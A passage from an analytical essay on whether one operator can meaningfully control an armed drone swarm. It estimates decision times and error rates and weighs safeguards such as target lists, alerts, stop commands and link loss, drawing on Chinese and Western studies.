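These assumptions are close to what people have achieved with far fewer drones. Engineers at an AVIC institute in Xi'an tested their touch, gesture and voice console on ten adults, who steered simulated drones around obstacles. With four drones, the combined controls took 3 seconds and were 89.85% accurate.

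Now suppose the operator confirms each match with a second device, which is just as fast and accurate as the first and makes its errors independently. If the confirmation rejects a match, the operator starts again with that drone. A match passes when the selection and the confirmation are both right or both wrong:

**0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82**

Each drone therefore needs, on average, 1 / 0.82, or about 1.22, rounds of six seconds, so all 200 take about 1,463 seconds, or 24 minutes. About 1.2% of the matches that pass (0.01 / 0.82) are wrong, which is two or three drones.

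NUDT's 2019 aircraft cruised at 19 metres per second. At that speed, a drone would fly about 11 kilometres in the first period and 28 in the second. It could circle while it waited, but a truck travelling at 60 kilometres per hour would have moved 10 and 24 kilometres in those periods.

The operator can save nearly all this time by dividing the drones into ten groups of twenty and making one selection per group.

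| Arrangement | Time | Distance flown | Drones sent wrongly, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 single selections | 10 minutes | 11 km | 20 |
| 200 selections with confirmation | 24 minutes | 28 km | 2 to 3 |
| 10 group selections | 30 seconds | 0.6 km | 20 |
| 10 group selections with confirmation | 73 seconds | 1.4 km | 2 to 3 |

Grouping makes errors fewer but larger, without changing the average number of drones sent to the wrong place. Without confirmation, there is a 35% chance that all ten groups go to the right place, and each mistake sends twenty drones to the wrong one.

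The operator also gives up the decision on each target. Selecting the correct group might send twenty drones to the right stretch of road, but the software would then choose twenty targets there without the operator approving any of them.

Even the time for a single selection doesn't include looking at the target. If the operator studied each image for twenty seconds and then took three seconds to make the selection, 200 drones would take 77 minutes. NUDT's main aircraft could fly for about an hour, so some would run out of power before the operator reached them.

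This is close to a worst case, because many drones in a real swarm would scout or jam rather than attack, and the attacks might come hours apart. At 23 seconds per decision, one person could handle at most two or three attacks a minute. An army could add operators, but it would need sixteen to get through all 200 decisions in five minutes, or one for every twelve or thirteen drones. CCTV boasted that a single technician could control 96 drones with Atlas.

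### What happens to people who supervise several drones

Chinese experiments on this question mostly involve a handful of vehicles. The AVIC test is useful because it varied the number of drones. With the touch screen alone, response time rose from 1.05 seconds with one drone to 4.5 seconds with four, and accuracy fell from 95.75% to 89.01%. Combining touch, gesture and voice made responses slower with one drone but a second and a half faster with four. The participants, aged 22 to 35, had two hours of training, so professionals might do better.

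In *Experiment research on situation awareness of the operators for unmanned aerial vehicle*, Yi, Song and colleagues (2006) tested thirty servicemen in ten teams at simulated drone controls. The servicemen became less aware of the situation as their workload rose. When approving attacks, an operator under pressure may still press the right buttons while losing track of what is happening around the target.

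Researchers at Tsinghua University have more recently studied which combinations of machines people can manage. In *Combinatorial Effects of Unmanned Vehicles on Operator's Mental Workload and Performance*, Huang, Alqatami and Zhang (2024) measured completion times and mental workload in search tasks with one or two drones and one or two ground vehicles. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave people an intelligent assistant that helped them assign unmanned vehicles. They tested how the number of these assistants, and how openly they showed their workings, affected people's workload, their awareness and whether they drifted out of the loop. Both experiments are relevant to assigning vehicles, but the largest group Huang and colleagues tested had four.

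Experiments outside China have involved larger groups. *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* describes a simulated wildfire mission in which participants managed fairly well with three drones but found more than six difficult. One reason is that the operator has to track how the drones affect one another, and the number of pairs rises from three with three drones to fifteen with six. The researchers let participants group drones into teams and manage the teams instead. As with the ten groups in the calculation, this made the mission easier, but participants no longer directed each aircraft.

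With enough automation, one person can supervise far more. Barca describes a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which one person used a virtual-reality interface to deploy 100 ground and air robots on urban missions. The researchers monitored operators' heart-rate variability, posture and speech to detect overload. According to ZME Science, the periods of overload were brief, and workload did not rise in proportion to the number of robots.

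This is the best evidence that one person can run a very large swarm. But simplified QR codes represented the hazards in those missions. A camera could identify each hazard by reading its code, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a soldier or a farmer.

The number of drones also changes during a battle, as some crash and others are used up in attacks. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how people cope with such changes. In two studies, 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7.

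After the swarm shrank by two drones between clips, participants tended to rate the workload the same as or higher than when its size had not changed. Several said that a drop felt like a relief, but some of the strain of following the larger swarm seemed to linger. After small increases, the ratings tended to be the same or lower. When the swarm grew by eight or more drones, participants became less accurate, and some described panic. The small changes had modest effects, and the participants were members of the public recruited online. Still, an operator might make more mistakes just after reinforcements arrived, when new attacks would also be likely to start.

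### When the software is usually right

The calculation gives two or three wrong approvals only if the operator judges each match independently of the machine. People often accept a suggestion because a machine made it, which is called automation bias. If the operator confirmed half of the wrong matches instead of a tenth, the share of matches that pass would rise to 0.81 + 0.05 = 0.86. Of those, 0.05 / 0.86, or 5.8%, would be wrong, which is about twelve drones out of 200. The operator would still spend 23 minutes on the task, and the log would still record that a person had confirmed every match.

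*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) reports a study in which seven people with drone experience and others without it watched videos of drone missions. The researchers examined how viewers judged the situation when a drone gave them incorrect information, and how readily they accepted the drones' explanations.

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses data from a more demanding task. Participants steered four drones with a joystick and searched the drones' images for threats, but could do only one of these at a time. They had help from an automatic threat detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and rated their trust in it after each trial. The set-up reproduces the temptation to skip checks well, because checking an image takes time away from steering, and participants have less reason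 to check when the detector seems better.

Making the software more reliable could therefore lead people to check it less. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass note in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* that earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether trust explains how much people check. If it does, an army could train operators to trust the software to the right degree.

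Operators can also lose too much trust in automation. Researchers at a Beijing Jiaotong University laboratory varied the frequency and intensity of automation failures at four levels while tracking participants' eye movements. *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* links these failures to worse performance, higher workload and lower trust. After a few wrong identifications, an operator might start checking everything, and the queue of waiting drones would grow.

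Displays can give operators some help in controlling individual attacks. In *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, Lim, Choi and colleagues had 30 volunteers fly reconnaissance and strike missions with several drones, using either a conventional ground station or one that adapted to their gaze and the state of the mission. A station like this could detect that an operator had approved an attack without looking at the target's image and prompt them to check it, but it could not detect whether they had understood the image.

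### Deciding before the drones take off

Military planners can reasonably reply that a person doesn't have to make every decision during the attack. Commanders can approve targets beforehand and limit where and when the drones may strike. The software can refer only doubtful cases to an operator, who can also keep the ability to stop the whole swarm.

The next table uses the four-part test to show whether each of these safeguards lets the operator see the target, understand what the swarm will do, choose or refuse the attack, and stop it in time.

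| Safeguard | See | Understand | Choose or refuse | Stop | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of particular targets | Yes, but earlier | Partly | Yes, but earlier | No | The list still applies, but nobody can change it |
| List of target types | No | Partly | No | No | The same |
| Limits on area and time | No | Partly | No | No | They still apply if the drone knows its position |
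| Alerts for doubtful cases | Flagged cases only | Flagged cases only | Flagged cases only | Only if an abort command exists | Nobody can answer |
| Group-wide stop | No | No | Only all attacks at once | Yes, if the operator knows in time | The command doesn't arrive |

A list of particular targets comes closest to approving each attack individually. A commander who studies pictures of a radar station and approves an attack on its known coordinates has decided on that target, with more time and information than any operator would have during the attack. But the commander can't take account of a repair crew or an ambulance that arrives after the approval.

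Approving a list of target types, such as "tanks and rocket launchers", gives the commander much weaker control over individual attacks, because the software decides what belongs to each type. Limits on area and time also give weak control over individual attacks. They can keep drones away from a town altogether, which may protect more people than a hurried operator would, but they don't determine whether a given truck inside the permitted area is a fair target.

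Chinese military writers are interested in a similar arrangement among human units. In the military newspaper *PLA Daily*, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu (2026) of the Air Force Research Institute describe how Ukraine's Delta system speeds up attacks. Once somebody posts a target to a shared map, a unit may strike it without asking for further permission, provided the target is in the unit's area and a superior has delegated the authority in advance.

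In the Ukrainian case, people in that unit can still look at the target before they fire. If an army gave the same standing permission to a swarm, it could remove that human check without rewording the rule. Xu and Feng themselves warn that delegating authority in advance doesn't mean simply pushing responsibility for the decision onto the lowest unit.

Their article concerns foreign wars and doesn't set a rule for Chinese operators. Other articles in the newspaper point in more than one direction:

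- The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) relays an article that prefers a model in which humans plan and AI executes, with some human oversight.
- A *PLA Daily* article on unmanned precision strikes (2026) argues that the traditional, human-led way of attacking targets one step at a time can hardly keep up with fast, high-intensity warfare.
- A *PLA Daily* article on flexible command (2026) calls for "dynamic authorisation" within a unified, centralised command.

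DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) describes how a front-line unit's authority would widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards, while major operations stayed under central command. According to the article, forces in recent wars missed opportunities because they had to seek approval level by level.

This affects how useful an "approve" button is. An operator who has to ask a superior before pressing it can't decide in three seconds, and one who may press it only during an emergency will have to decide under the worst conditions.

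### Asking only about the doubtful cases

Alerts would save a lot of time if the software could identify which of its proposals were likely to be wrong. Suppose it proposes 200 attacks, of which 20 are mistakes, and flags 30 as doubtful, including 15 of the mistakes. At 23 seconds each, the operator can review the flagged attacks in eleven and a half minutes. Even if the operator judges all 30 correctly, the five mistakes that the software didn't flag go ahead without review.

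A designer could have the software flag more cases, but each extra one takes another 23 seconds. It might work better to flag cases based on the stakes as well as the software's confidence level. For example, any target near a house could go to the operator, even if the software calculated a 99% probability that it was a tank.

The operator also has to notice the alert. In the prototype swarm display by Wang and colleagues, warning visibility scored lowest of all the features. *Cognitive Mechanisms in Drone Delivery Interaction Interfaces*, an eye-tracking study at Huaqiao University by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, compared pop-ups that appear when something happens with ones that stay on the screen. It covered four levels of difficulty and both trained and untrained users. The 32 participants with usable data worked with delivery drones. With an armed swarm, a constant display would have to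 compete with the target images for space, while sudden pop-ups could interrupt an operator during a decision.

The drone's default when nobody answers matters more than the design of the alert. The army loses a target if the drone waits for an answer and the operator misses the alert. But if the drone attacks after ten seconds of silence, an operator with three alerts will in effect approve whichever one they reach last.

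### Stopping everything at once

A group-wide stop is the easiest command to build and the quickest to use, because stopping 200 drones takes the operator the same effort as stopping two. The drones could respond by circling or climbing away, though a drone in the last second or two of its dive might be unable to do either.

The command is a poor substitute for refusing a single attack. An operator who sees a drone heading for a bus would have to call off every other attack too, perhaps while friendly troops depended on them. Some operators would do so at once, but others would hesitate until it was too late. The operator also has to know about the bus, and a stop button doesn't provide that information.

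A better design would let the operator stop one drone, one group, everything within a circle drawn on the map, or the whole swarm. The circle is most useful when the operator can see the bus but doesn't know which drone is attacking it. The swarm would have to close the circle to every drone, or another one might take over the attack.

### When the link fails

Every command given during a mission needs a radio link. Xu and Feng cite reports that Russian jammers such as the Krasukha-4 can cut the control link of small attack drones within 35 kilometres. A drone flying at 19 metres per second from the edge of that area towards the jammer would be out of contact for about half an hour. In that time it could find, identify and attack several targets if it carried enough weapons, and the operator would find out only afterwards, if at all.

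Target lists and limits on area and time still work under jamming because the drone carries them on board. That makes them the most valuable safeguards in that situation, even though they do badly on most of the four questions. An area limit can still fail if the enemy feeds the drone false satellite positions, because the drone may then attack outside the permitted area while its software locates it inside.

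AVIC's engineers proposed giving a drone more autonomy when it loses contact, so that it can finish its task safely, and less autonomy when the task is safety-critical. An attack by a drone that has lost contact meets both conditions, and the engineers don't explain which rule should take priority.

Designers could make permission to attack expire. For example, each drone could need a new signal from the operator every thirty seconds, and without one it could keep searching but not strike. It would fly at most 570 metres before its permission expired. The operator could still refuse an attack under jamming, because a missing signal would count as a refusal. But an enemy could then stop every attack by jamming the signal, and both NUDT and CETC advertise their swarms as able to keep operating under jamming.
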